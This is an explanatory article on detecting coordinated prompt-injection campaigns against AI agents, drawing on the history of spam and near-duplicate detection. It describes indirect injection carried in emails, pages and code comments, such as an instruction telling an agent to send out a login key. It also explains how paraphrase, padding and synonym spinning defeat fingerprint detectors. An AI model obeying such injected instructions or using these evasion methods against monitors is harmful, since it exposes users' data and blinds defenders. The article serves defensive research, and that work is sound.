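# What spam and botnet detection history teaches about spotting coordinated attacks on AI agents

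## Coordinated prompt injection and how similarity detection works

Coordinated prompt injection is an attack on many AI agents at once. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. A campaign is a set of these attacks launched towards one goal by one actor, or by several acting together.

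Similarity detection tries to identify a campaign by finding similar messages. A defender collects the messages that reached different agents, measures how alike they are and groups those whose similarity passes a threshold, without using labels for which messages belong together. Search engineers developed the basic methods in the 1990s to find copied web pages, and by 2004 researchers were applying them to spam. Those methods depend on bulk senders reusing their text. An attacker can avoid this reuse by having a language model paraphrase every copy, changing the words while keeping the instruction's effect.

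### How an instruction gets into an agent

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch reference material from a database and may reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and its settings. The environment runs the tool, the result goes into the model's context (the running text the model reads before each step), and the loop starts again.

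That shared context makes agents vulnerable. An ordinary program can keep its inputs in separate channels, whereas an agent puts the developer's trusted instructions in the same text as a web page written by a stranger. Separators mark where one ends and the other begins, but the model still processes everything as one sequence and can mistake text from the web page for an instruction from the user.

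An attacker can inject an instruction directly, by typing it into the prompt, or indirectly, by hiding it in material that the agent will read later. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives emails, documents and calendar invites as examples of such material. Indirect injection suits a campaign because one planted page can reach every agent that opens it, and the attacker needs no access to any of them.

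### Why a guardrail can stop an attack and miss the campaign

Many defences check one item or one session at a time. A session is one stretch of an agent's work before its context clears. Google described classifiers of this kind in June 2025. When a user asks the Gemini assistant about their mail or files, the classifiers check that content for malicious instructions and filter out what they detect.

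*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this leaves out. A coding agent reads a comment on a proposed code change containing an instruction to send out a private login key. The agent's guardrail flags a suspicious tool call and closes the event. Minutes later, another team's customer-support agent receives a paraphrase of the same instruction, then a data-analysis agent receives a third version. Each guardrail may well block its own copy, but nobody learns that the three are connected, so nobody looks for a fourth that got through.

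*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) points out that privacy rules can forbid two services at the same company from sharing users' prompts with each other. An attack that one service discovers today may have gone unnoticed in another for months.

Pooling all sessions in one place does not guarantee detection, at least when no single message carries the whole instruction. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested two detectors built on the same language model, one that read a single session at a time and one that read the full log of all sessions at once. Both caught roughly half as many attacks when the test moved to ones that a program had rewritten so that no single session gave them away. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each part and one family of models. Copies of a complete instruction should be easier to connect than scattered pieces, but someone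 still has to decide what to compare.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a message is malicious, whether it resembles another message, and whether one actor sent both are three questions, and answering one does not answer the other two.

Whether a message is malicious depends on context outside its text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, an agent that obeys the sentence has fallen for an injection, but if the user told the agent to follow the document's instructions, sending the report is what the user wanted. The text is the same in both cases, so no similarity measure could distinguish the attack from the legitimate instruction.

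Similarity between two texts doesn't show that either is malicious, since two copies of a harmless company newsletter are also nearly identical. It is also weaker evidence of a common sender than it seems, because two strangers can copy the same injection from a public write-up. Different wording doesn't rule out a common sender, since one person can write two injections that share almost no words.

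Park and colleagues deliberately separate whether sessions share an attacker from whether any one session is unsafe. They imagine a proxy in front of all of an organisation's agents that scores pairs of sessions for a common attacker, even where no single session looks unsafe. (Their campaigns have exactly one attacker, which is narrower than the usage here.) Gill and colleagues instead start with a detector that flags a suspicious prompt, and other services then search their own logs for similar prompts. Similarity measures show only how alike prompts are. Inferring a common sender also requires an argument that independent senders would have been unlikely to produce the same likeness by chance or by copying.

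### Measuring the overlap of words

Similarity detection has four steps: represent each item in a form that a computer can compare, measure how similar pairs of items are, set a threshold, and form groups from the pairs that pass it.

One of the oldest representations in use is a set of short word sequences. In 1997 Broder, Glassman and colleagues, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, called these sequences shingles. The procedure strips out formatting and capital letters, slides a window of fixed length along the text and keeps each distinct sequence once. The likeness of two texts is then their Jaccard overlap, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

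J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same set of shingles). Three harmless sentences show how it behaves.

- A: Please send the sales report to Maria before noon on Friday.
- B: Please send the sales report to Maria before noon on Monday.
- C: Could you email Maria the sales figures by midday Friday?

With a window of three words, A's eleven words produce nine shingles, starting with "please send the" and "send the sales" and ending with "noon on Friday". B also has nine and differs from A only in the last. The two share eight of ten distinct shingles, so their overlap is 0.8. C has eight shingles, from "could you email" to "by midday Friday", none of which occur in A, so their overlap is 0 out of 17. A fourth sentence, which adds "do not" before "send" in A, makes the contrast sharper.

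| Compared with A | Shared shingles | Distinct shingles in both | Jaccard overlap | Same request as A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (Monday for Friday) | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | No, another day |
| A with "do not" added | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | No, the opposite |
| C (the paraphrase) | 0 | 17 | 0.00 | Yes |

The similarity score collapses because shingles overlap. Each word in the middle of a sentence belongs to three shingles, so replacing one word changes three of them, and a few well-spaced replacements change them all. Single-word shingles are less sensitive to replacements. With them, A and C share "Maria", "the", "sales" and "Friday", four words out of 17, for a score of 0.24. But unrelated messages also share words like "the". *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) notes in a footnote that short shingles make different documents look similar, while long ones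 obscure real similarities.

The example is not unusual. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured the overlap in single tokens (roughly, words) between texts built for the test. The average overlap was about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal, but only about 0.06 between an instruction and a faithful full rewrite.

### Fingerprints that stay close

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow when there are billions of texts, so engineers compress each text into a fingerprint, a short code that is equal or close for similar texts. One way to compute it is SimHash, which the computer scientist Moses Charikar devised in 2002. In the version Manku and colleagues applied at Google, the program first turns a page into features, mostly its words, and gives each a weight. It hashes each feature into a string of 64 bits that looks random but is always the same for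 that feature. For each of the 64 positions, it adds the weights of the features whose bit is 1 and subtracts the weights of those whose bit is 0. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the total is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative.

A four-bit example shows why this works. Suppose that three words have the hashes 1011, 1001 and 0011, each with weight 1. The totals are +1, −3, +1 and +3, so the fingerprint is 1011. If we replace the third word with one whose hash is 1101, the totals become +3, −1, −1 and +3, and the fingerprint becomes 1001. The two fingerprints differ in one position, so their Hamming distance is 1. Every word contributes to the total at every position, so changing a few words in a long page flips only a few bits. Changing most of the words flips many bits, so SimHash misses a thorough paraphrase for the same reason that shingles do. Gill and colleagues still used SimHash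 as a baseline for their own system in 2025.

### From pairs to groups

Broder and colleagues ran the procedure on 30 million web pages collected in April 1996. They used ten-word shingles and sampled one in 25. They connected two pages whenever the estimated overlap passed 50%, then grouped all pages that were connected directly or through other pages. This gave 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million pages. In 2.1 million of the groups, all the pages were exact copies.

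Joining items by links can put dissimilar items in the same group, because resemblance does not carry over from pair to pair. Successive drafts of a paper resemble each other, but the first and the hundredth may not. Course notes from Princeton University give the extreme example of a hundred items with values from 1.00 to 1.99 and a threshold of 0.01. Each item is close enough to its neighbour to be linked, so all hundred end up in one group. This helps detect a campaign whose instruction changes a little with each rewording, since the versions stay in one group. However, shared boilerplate can also link unrelated senders.

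Broder and colleagues dealt with boilerplate by ignoring any shingle that appeared on more than a thousand pages. They found that nearly all of these shingles were machine-generated and that some made different pages look similar. A spam defender who did the same could miss a campaign, because text shared by a thousand messages may be the spam.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. According to Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, a model computes a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, taking the surrounding words into account, and then combines these lists into one for the whole text, often by averaging. The combined list typically has a few hundred to a few thousand entries.

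The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It equals the sum of the lists' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

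This is the obvious remedy for the collapse in similarity between A and C. Gill and colleagues build on it, reasoning that minor rewording or a swapped synonym barely changes an embedding. They also shrink the embedding into a fingerprint by keeping only the sign of each number, 1 for positive and 0 otherwise, so they can use Hamming distance in place of the cosine.

It is less clear how widely the remedy works. Baidya notes that what counts as similar depends on the model's training, so a model that learned to match paraphrases may do badly at matching a question with its answer. Short texts are a particular worry because an injected instruction may be only a sentence long. *PTEB* (2025), a test of embedding models on paraphrases written by language models, suggests that single words have a disproportionate effect in short texts and can distort the embedding.

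Embeddings are also sensitive to wording in ways that have little to do with meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 for two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well". Negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. Frias found that an order to withhold a study drug from certain patients and the same order with "administer" in place of "withhold" scored 0.96. A security bulletin telling staff not to follow an injected instruction could therefore score as more similar to the injection than a reworded copy of the injection does.

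### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 pairs of messages, 40 of which belong together. It reports 50 pairs as matches, and 30 of those reports are right. Precision is the share of reports that are right, 30 out of 50, or 0.6. Recall is the share of true matches that the detector finds, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly flags, 20 out of 960, or about 2%. If true matches were much rarer than in this example, the same rate would produce more false reports than correct ones.

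All three figures depend on the threshold. When Manku and colleagues tested SimHash on eight billion web pages, a limit of three differing bits out of 64 gave precision and recall of about 0.75 each. Lowering the limit missed more true copies, and raising it produced more false matches.

AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random true match above a random non-match, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Google's teaching page *ROC and AUC* stresses that this figure doesn't depend on the threshold. That makes AUC good for comparing detectors but a poor guide to deploying one, since a deployed detector needs a specific threshold.

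Frias's results show how large that gap can be. When pairs had equal word overlap, the best two of nine embedding set-ups distinguished paraphrases from reversals with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, so embeddings do hold information about meaning. But the best cut-offs for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale. At five thresholds that existing software uses, no set-up got above 0.70 in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of pair and is 0.5 for guessing. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task. Still, a defender who fixes one cosine threshold for all incoming text should expect to lose much of the useful information in the embedding.

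Sentences A and C share no three-word sequence, but they have the same recipient, kind of document and deadline, because dropping any of these would change the request. An injection also has parts that must survive rewording, called invariants. It may need a particular link or payment address, and it needs the agent to take a particular action. Defenders can recognise a reworded campaign only if they find an invariant that the attacker cannot easily change too.

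## Shared signatures for bulk email and the random text that broke them

Early bulk email carried the same text in every copy, so mail providers could recognise a message as bulk when many unrelated people received it. They reduced each message to a fingerprint, often called a signature, and compared signatures across organisations.

The simplest signature is a cryptographic hash such as MD5. Identical messages get the same hash, and changing one character produces an unrelated one. Lonn (1999) described on a mailing list how sites could pool counts of these hashes. A site that had seen the same message body 51 times would report that count to neighbouring sites, which would add 51 to their own counts. Each site would start rejecting the message once its total reached a limit it had chosen, perhaps 100.

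Later that year, a post by nbecker (1999) to the Exim mail server's mailing list described a shared MD5 database that had actually run. It was built on spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The database worked fairly well when a trap received a message before ordinary users did, but this didn't happen often. Every pooled system has some version of this problem because somebody has to receive the first copies.

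### Counting copies and collecting complaints

Two larger systems grew out of this idea. Vipul Ved Prakash released the first prototype of Vipul's Razor in 1998, and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) went into production in the winter of 2000–2001. Both compare signatures. In an interview with Haskins (2005) in *ISPadmin*, Prakash explained that Razor uses its users' reports to predict whether a message is spam, while DCC only estimates how many people received it.

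According to the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) manual, *DCC(8)*, the recipient's mail software computes several signatures, which DCC calls checksums, for each incoming message. It sends them to a nearby server with the number of recipients. The server adds that number to its running total for each checksum and returns the totals. If a total exceeds the recipient's own threshold and the sender is not on the recipient's list of approved bulk senders, the software can reject the message. Servers also send each other the checksums of bulk mail, so a mailing that sends only a few copies to each of many organisations still builds up a high count.

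This works without anyone having to understand the message. It also needs little network traffic, one exchange of packets of about 150 bytes per message, and the servers never see the text. This would appeal to organisations that run AI agents and can't share their users' prompts. But the count is only useful if the copies produce the same checksum.

### One mailing, many signatures

Robert Hall of AT&T saw the weakness early. In a patent filed in 1999, *System and method for counteracting message filtering*, Hall analysed what happens when a spammer divides an address list into parts and sends each part a different version of the message. (AT&T received the patent in 2003. The Register's *AT&T patents anti-spam circumvention technique* (2003) passed on a journalist's speculation that the company might use it to sue spammers, an idea the journalist then rejected.)

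The mathematics is simple for a long list. Let A be the number of recipients who report spam and m the number of versions. A given version escapes all of them with a probability of about e^(−A/m), so the chance that somebody reports every version is

P ≈ (1 − e^(−A/m))^m

For a 90% chance, a mailing with one version needs two or three reporters on the list, one with 100 versions needs about 690, and one with 1,000 versions needs about 9,200. The required number of reporters grows slightly faster than the number of versions.

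A defender might settle for catching most versions instead of all of them, but with 1,000 reporters and 1,000 versions, about 37% of the versions would still never reach a reporter. If every recipient gets a unique version, exact matching catches nothing, however many people report their copies.

All this assumes defenders can't tell that the versions belong together. Hall thought a clever detector might match messages despite changes in spacing or punctuation, but expected far more trouble from paragraphs that made the same pitch in different words. In 1999 a person had to write those paragraphs before software could shuffle them, but language models can now write them. Hall concluded that researchers should give up on duplicate detection and work on methods such as cryptographic authentication.

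Spammers could more easily add a few random characters, which anti-spam developers called hash busters, to each copy. Readers hardly noticed them, but they gave each copy a different MD5 code. Spammers also varied the message's encoding in ways readers would never see.

Defenders responded by computing signatures from less of the message. DCC's main checksums are "fuzzy", meaning they ignore many personal greetings and hash busters. DCC's developers have changed these checksums several times as spam evolved. The second version of Vipul's Razor decoded each message and converted it to plain text before computing signatures, so that they covered what the recipient saw. It also ran four kinds of signature side by side, including Nilsimsa.

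### Nilsimsa and the padding contest

Nilsimsa, like SimHash, gives similar texts similar codes, but it works with characters, while SimHash mostly uses words. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (Damiani et al., 2004) adapted it for mail. The program slides a five-character window along the text and hashes each combination of three characters it collects from the window to one of 256 counters. It divides each counter by its usual level in a large collection of mail, then writes a 1 for counters whose ratio is above the median and a 0 for the rest, which gives a 256-bit code.

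The score for two messages is the number of matching bits minus 128. Two random codes agree on about 128 bits, so they score around 0, and identical codes score 128. Nilsimsa's designer had proposed treating any score above 24 as a match. If the bits behaved like coin flips, the standard deviation would be 8 and unrelated messages would pass that threshold about once in 740 comparisons. (Damiani and colleagues give a probability ten times smaller, which looks like a slip.) At that rate, a database of a million known spam messages would produce more than a thousand chance matches for every incoming email. Damiani's team raised the threshold to 54, where the theoretical chance is about 7 in a trillion, and found no false positives in a test with 2,500 legitimate messages and 2,500 spam messages.

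They then attacked their own system. Adding random characters had little effect because they raise all the counters about equally. The average score stayed above 54 even when the random text was two and a half times as long as the message. The code also survived replacing up to 20% of the text with synonyms. Swapping scattered characters for lookalikes did more damage, but the score held until about a fifth of the characters had changed, by which point the message was hard to read.

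Text designed to change the code was far more effective. By choosing characters that raised particular counters, the researchers could keep a copy from matching its original by adding text only 10% as long as the message. They proposed computing several codes with different hash functions, because text aimed at one function did not fool another. An attacker would then have to defeat all of them, which would make the message much longer.

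Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008), in *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection*, repeated the random-character test with 20 spam messages. They reproduced the original curve and extended it. With slightly more random text than the 2004 test had used, the average score fell below the threshold of 54. They rightly called the earlier conclusion misleading, since a spammer who can add 250% random text can easily add 350%. They also objected to using averages, because an average above the threshold doesn't show how many individual pairs would match.

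To fix this, they took many short, fixed-length samples from random places in the message and computed a Nilsimsa code for each. Padding at the end of the message then doesn't change the samples taken from the original text. They reported much better resistance to random characters, while legitimate mail was wrongly matched about as often as before. But they tested only that one attack, and reworded text would produce different samples wherever in the message they were taken.

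Sarafijanovic (2008) found that legitimate emails also matched unrelated ones fairly often. Real messages share letter patterns, so their codes are not fully random. A filter can compensate by requiring more matching copies before it blocks anything, but then more of each spam mailing gets through before blocking starts.

### I-Match: hashing the words in the middle

A different approach is to work out which words identify a message and ignore the others. *Collection Statistics for Fast Duplicate Document Detection* (Chowdhury, Frieder and colleagues, 2002) describes I-Match, an algorithm designed to do this for web pages and other document collections. Researchers later applied it to spam.

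I-Match first measures how rare each word is. In a collection of N documents, a word that occurs in n of them gets the score

idf = log(N / n)

where idf stands for inverse document frequency. The program discards words with very low scores, because words like "the" say little about a document's content. It also discards words with very high scores, which are often misspellings or random strings. It puts the remaining words in alphabetical order, keeps each one once and hashes the whole list into a single code. Two documents match if their codes are identical.

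In an invented example, the collection has a million emails, word scores use base-10 logarithms, and the rule keeps words that score between 2 and 5. The message is "The garden sale has tulip bulbs qx7vt", where "qx7vt" is a hash buster.

| Word | Emails containing it | idf | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900,000 | 0.05 | No, too common |
| has | 400,000 | 0.40 | No, too common |
| sale | 8,000 | 2.10 | Yes |
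| garden | 5,000 | 2.30 | Yes |
| bulbs | 1,000 | 3.00 | Yes |
| tulip | 200 | 3.70 | Yes |
| qx7vt | 1 | 6.00 | No, too rare |

I-Match hashes the list "bulbs, garden, sale, tulip". A second copy of the message with a different random string produces the same list and so the same code, and reordering the words doesn't change the code either. The kind of padding that defeated MD5 therefore doesn't work against I-Match.

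Replacing "tulip" with "daffodil", another moderately rare word, changes the list to "bulbs, daffodil, garden, sale", and the new hash has nothing in common with the first one. The two lists still share three of their five distinct words, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6, but the hashes don't preserve that overlap. Adding an unrelated word such as "violin" to the end of the original message would also break the match. A spammer who knows this will pad messages with dictionary words, which are harder to filter out than gibberish.

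I-Match gains speed in return. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it on four collections, the largest with 528,023 documents, and found it five to six times faster than a streamlined version of the shingling method. It also puts each document in exactly one group, which prevents the chains that can link dissimilar documents under shingling. It still handles short texts poorly, since the filtering may remove every word. DCC similarly cannot compute its fuzzy checksums for very small messages.

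### Several word lists instead of one

*Improved robustness of signature-based near-replica detection via lexicon randomization* (Kolcz, Chowdhury and Alspector, 2004) describes a way to recover some of the lost matches. I-Match keeps only words that appear in a list called the lexicon. The method makes several randomised versions of this list, computes a signature for each message with each version, and accepts two messages as copies if any of their signatures agree.

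In the garden example, one of the lists might lack both "tulip" and "daffodil". Under that list, both messages reduce to "bulbs, garden, sale" and match again. A match under one list is enough, so the messages don't have to match under the others.

In experiments on large sets of web pages and spam emails, the method consistently beat ordinary I-Match, raising recall by as much as 40–60% in relative terms. If I-Match had found half of the true copies, for example, a gain of that size would mean finding 70–80% of them.

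By a rough calculation, the method helps little once a spammer replaces more than one word. Suppose there are ten lists, each lacking a random 30% of the words. A replacement leaves a list's signature unchanged only if the list lacks both the old word and the new one, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The chance that at least one of the ten lists lacks both is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. That chance falls to about 8% with two replaced words and below 1% with three.

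More lists would help, but the defender would need about 100 to get back to better-than-even odds after two replacements, and about 1,000 after three. For each further word the attacker replaces, the defender has to compute, store and look up roughly ten times as many signatures. Shorter lists would slow this growth, but they would also reduce more unrelated messages to the same few words. Lexicon randomisation therefore works well against a handful of changes but fails against a full paraphrase.

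Kolcz and Chowdhury (2007) later strengthened I-Match by considering a word's context when deciding whether it should affect the signature. In experiments on a real email collection, this made dedicated attacks almost 100 times harder in some cases. The practical value of that increase depends on how hard the attack was before. If software alters the messages, even a hundredfold increase may require only some extra computing time.

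Dictionary words also helped spammers against filters that don't look for copies. A Bayesian filter learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence from the words in a new message. Two suspicious words might make a message 200 times more likely to be spam than legitimate mail. If the spammer adds five harmless words, each four times as common in legitimate mail, those odds are divided by 1,024 and the filter rates the message as more likely legitimate than spam. The padding works best when the spammer can guess which words appear in the recipient's normal mail, which is easier when a whole company shares one filter than when the filter is trained on one person's inbox. According to Prakash and Adam O'Donnell's *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (ACM Queue, 2005), Bayesian filters perform best when trained on one person's inbox.

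### Wanted bulk mail

Even a perfect signature only shows that many people received the same message, and newsletters, mailing lists and order confirmations are bulk mail too. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) FAQ tells users that apparent false positives are probably bulk mail that DCC correctly detected but the user wanted. That is a fair description of DCC, but it leaves recipients with the hard task of listing every source they approve. To illustrate its effectiveness, the project reasons that if 80% of mail is spam and DCC flags 70% of all mail, then it catches 88% of spam. That only follows if none of the flagged mail is legitimate, but DCC also flags bulk mail that users want.

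Razor relied on people's judgement instead, so a user could report a newsletter as spam by mistake or out of spite. The first version occasionally blocked legitimate bulk mail for this reason. The second added a trust system in which reporters gained influence by agreeing with reporters who were already trusted, and users could also withdraw a signature's spam label. Prakash told Haskins that to corrupt the system, a spammer would first have to earn trust by correctly reporting other people's spam. He said Razor was about 90% accurate in 2005, while commercial products that used the same reports with more kinds of signature reached 98% or higher. These are a vendor's own figures, but they fit the idea that several kinds of signature are harder to evade than one.

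Prakash and O'Donnell described the trade-off with two measures. Multiplicity is how many variations of one spam message a single fingerprint covers, and cross-class collision is how readily the fingerprint also covers legitimate mail. Making a fingerprint looser tends to raise both. Their system used six fingerprinting algorithms that worked differently and disregarded any fingerprint found to match both spam and legitimate messages.

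Defenders of AI agents should expect the same difficulty. In one day, thousands of coding agents may read the same installation guide, which includes instructions to run commands, so a filter that relied only on high counts would flag ordinary text on the web.

### What a public service gives away

A shared service needs many participants, and DCC's public servers accept anonymous queries. The manual describes a privacy risk in which someone who has the text of a message might be able to find out whether a DCC user has received it. This isn't evidence that spammers exploited such queries, but a spammer could use them to learn when a mailing had reached a high count and needed a new version. Limits on anonymous queries slow this down but don't prevent it.

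DCC's source code is public, so spammers can compute the checksums on their own machines, without using the service, and keep changing the text until two versions get different checksums.

Razor's fourth kind of signature addressed this by hashing only a section of the message, chosen by a random number that changed every so often, so a spammer could not know in advance which section would be hashed. But Razor had to keep the full text of reported spam to compute new signatures after every change. Damiani and colleagues saw a similar problem with fully unpredictable codes, which nobody can compute and store ahead of time. As a compromise, they suggested a fixed set of public hash functions, from which the mail server picks two at random for each check.

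Work on fingerprinting continued after this. In *Automatically detecting spam at the cloud level using text fingerprints*, Tibeica and Toma (2012), of the security company Bitdefender, proposed another algorithm that gives similar texts similar signatures, and DCC's developers released a new version of their software in March 2024. Some newer work looks for patterns in the links instead of the wording. *Boosting URL detection with syntactic features in spam emails* (2025) ignores a link's domain name and extracts a pattern from the rest of the address, allowing some parts to be random. If a spammer fills those parts with new characters for every recipient, the pattern will still match until the spammer changes how the software builds the links.

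## Finding web articles rewritten by synonym software

Email spammers mostly disguised their copies by adding text. By the early 2010s, web spammers were using software that replaced the words themselves, which is closer to how an attacker might reword a prompt injection for each agent. *DSpin*, a 2014 paper by Zhang, Wang and Voelker, describes how the most popular of these tools worked and how defenders could use the tool's synonym list to detect articles it had rewritten.

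Search engines rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it, so spammers posted articles on other people's sites, each with a link to the site they wanted to promote. Posting the same article everywhere became risky when Google began penalising duplicate content. Rewriting by hand was slow, and freelancers charged $2 to $8 an hour for it. One seller offered to rewrite and post 500 articles with software for $5. The software's articles often read awkwardly, but they only had to look original to a search engine.

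### How The Best Spinner rewrote an article

The Best Spinner cost $77 a year, and spammers on forums treated it as the standard tool for "spinning", their word for this kind of rewriting. It used a synonym dictionary that its makers compiled by hand, which might list "house", "residence" and "household" under "home". The program marked every word or phrase it could replace, listed the alternatives and chose among them for each new version. A user could produce thousands of versions with a few clicks, and other software then posted them through proxies, which hid the spammer's internet address.

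Users could set the program to replace every word, or one in every two, three or four. Its manual advised changing at least one word in four, on the grounds that duplicate checkers such as CopyScape compared sequences of at least four words (the shingles described earlier) because shorter ones matched too many unrelated pages. Changing every fourth word alters every four-word sequence, so this was the least rewriting that would defeat the checker.

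The program could also submit each version to CopyScape to check that it passed. Its users were therefore adaptive attackers, who know the detector and change their attack in response.

### Comparing the words that stayed the same

The program downloaded the latest dictionary every time it started, so every customer had a copy. Zhang and colleagues bought the program, worked out how it encrypted the dictionary and recovered 92,386 entries containing about 750,000 synonyms. They could then divide any article into words the program could change and words it couldn't. Their detector, DSpin, computes the Jaccard overlap between two articles using only the words the program couldn't change.

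Take two invented sentences:

- The best way to clean a Nikon D90 is with a soft cloth.
- The ideal method to wipe a Nikon D90 is with a gentle fabric.

The two sentences share three of 17 distinct four-word sequences, an overlap of 0.18. If the dictionary lists every word except "Nikon" and "D90", both sentences reduce to those two words and the overlap is 1.

On average, only 6% of an article's words were unchangeable, or about 30 in a 500-word article. Comparing so few words is fast, but a short text may have too few to compare. DSpin ignored pages with fewer than two unchangeable words, and the researchers also discarded pages with fewer than 50 words in total.

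For a controlled test, they took a 482-word article about mobile advertising and spun it five times under each of 16 combinations of settings. These are the average similarity scores when the program could use up to three synonyms for each word:

| Words the program tried to replace | Four-word shingles | Unchangeable words |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 50.1% | 93.5% |
| One in three | 47.5% | 92.4% |
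| One in two | 30.5% | 94.6% |
| All | 23.2% | 80.2% |
| Unrelated articles, for comparison | 20.1% | 27.8% |

When the tool could replace any word and had up to ten synonyms for each, the shingle score fell to 21.1%, almost the same as for unrelated articles. The score for unchangeable words was above 90% in 12 of the 16 combinations and never below 74.9%. It was below 100% partly because the tool could also replace whole phrases, and DSpin sometimes counted words inside those phrases as unchangeable.

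The shingle score at the one-in-four setting is higher than the manual's reasoning implies. About 84% of the words still matched the original article. The program kept the original word among the alternatives unless the user removed it, so it sometimes "replaced" a word with itself and left some four-word sequences intact.

The 20.1% for unrelated articles is also odd, since articles on different subjects should share almost no four-word sequences. The averages may have included each article's comparison with itself, which would add 20 percentage points in a group of five. If so, heavy spinning reduced the real shingle overlap to nearly nothing, and the gap between spun and unrelated articles in shared unchangeable words was wider than the table shows.

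Relying on so few words risks false matches, for example when two different pages contain the same foreign text or symbols, so DSpin also compares the changeable words in each matching pair. The software may have replaced the same word with different synonyms in two versions of an article, so DSpin counts two words as equivalent if the dictionary connects them directly or through one other word. Unrelated articles score 59.4% on this check, which makes it a poor detector on its own. It is also slow, so DSpin runs it only on pairs that have already matched on unchangeable words.

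In a larger test, the researchers spun 30 articles 20 times each, replacing one word in three. They identified all 600 versions and matched them to their sources by comparing the words the spinner could not change. The test favoured the detector, which used the same dictionary as the spinner.

### Spun pages on abused wikis

To find real spam, Zhang and colleagues paid a seller who promised more than 15,000 links. The seller's list of pages carrying the links led them to 797 wikis that spammers were abusing. They analysed 1.2 million pages collected from these wikis in December 2012. After they removed exact duplicates and pages that were nearly empty, full of links or not in English, 427,881 pages remained. DSpin identified 225,070 of them, or 53%, as spun.

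The researchers didn't know which tools the spammers had used, so this result is better evidence than the 600-article test that the method works outside the laboratory. They also inspected one pair of pages from each of 198 groups, half from the wikis and half from an article directory called GoArticles. They found no unrelated pairs, so the true rate of false matches is probably below about 1.5%. The number of spun pages DSpin missed is unknown.

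The wiki pages formed 12,783 groups. Four-fifths had nine pages or fewer, but the average group was spread over 12 domains. The most widely spread one had 716 pages on 228 domains, and a wiki that checked only its own pages would have missed most of a group like that. Nearly three-quarters of the groups appeared within a single day, so posting time could have been another clue, though the researchers didn't test it.

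On GoArticles, a fifth of the groups spanned more than a month. The researchers suggest that different spammers may have spun the same article at different times, so a group was not necessarily one spammer's campaign.

DSpin excluded links from its comparison because spammers could change them from one version to the next. Some spammers did make a new link for every page, but large campaigns usually linked to the same domains repeatedly. In wiki groups with fewer than 100 pages, the number of distinct linked domains averaged 56% of the number of pages, compared with about 16% in larger groups.

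### How spammers could respond

Zhang and colleagues expected spammers to adapt if search engines adopted DSpin. For example, the makers of the synonym software could change its dictionary more often, since 94% of the words were still the same after 138 days. The researchers thought frequent changes would leave fewer synonyms available at any one time and make the text worse, though probably still good enough for link spam.

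The makers could also keep the dictionary on their own servers and do the rewriting there. Zhang and colleagues noted in their conference slides that this would add network costs, but in the paper they expected cheap hijacked computers to keep the business profitable. Defenders could respond by submitting their own articles and seeing which words never changed. This works only while anyone can pay to use the tool. If a spammer kept a tool private, defenders would have to infer the unchangeable words from spam they had already collected.

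Synonym tools remained in use for years afterwards. *Tortured phrases* (2021) describes Spinbot, a free web service that turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", and reports similarly strange wording in scientific papers. Such phrases suggest that software rewrote a text, but they don't show which text it started from.

*Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) found a related trade-off with another tool, SpinnerChief. Classifiers were better at recognising its output as machine-written when it replaced 19% of the words instead of 13%, but text-matching software becomes less effective at finding the source as more words change.

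### What a language model leaves unchanged

A language model has no synonym list for a defender to recover. It can replace any word, reorder the sentences and still produce fluent text, so it doesn't have to leave strange phrases behind. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite published health studies into three new manuscripts and told them to avoid plagiarism detection. A leading plagiarism checker gave the manuscripts overall similarity scores of 14% to 26%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%. The manuscripts contained no tortured phrases. Each took about two hours to make, including manual corrections.

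The same researchers had more success when they ignored the wording. They searched for papers that used one large US health survey to study the same possible cause and outcome, then checked the candidates by hand. They found 411 redundant papers covering 156 pairs of cause and outcome. Each pair served the same purpose as DSpin's unchangeable words, since a paper about a different pair would be a different study. But the researchers had to list the causes and outcomes in advance, and a match doesn't show that a model wrote the papers.

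Names and numbers are more specific. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, had three language models each rewrite the same 200 news articles. A detector based on five-word shingles, with a threshold of 0.6, connected none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. A second detector extracted the names, dates, numbers and quotations from each article and measured how many were new:

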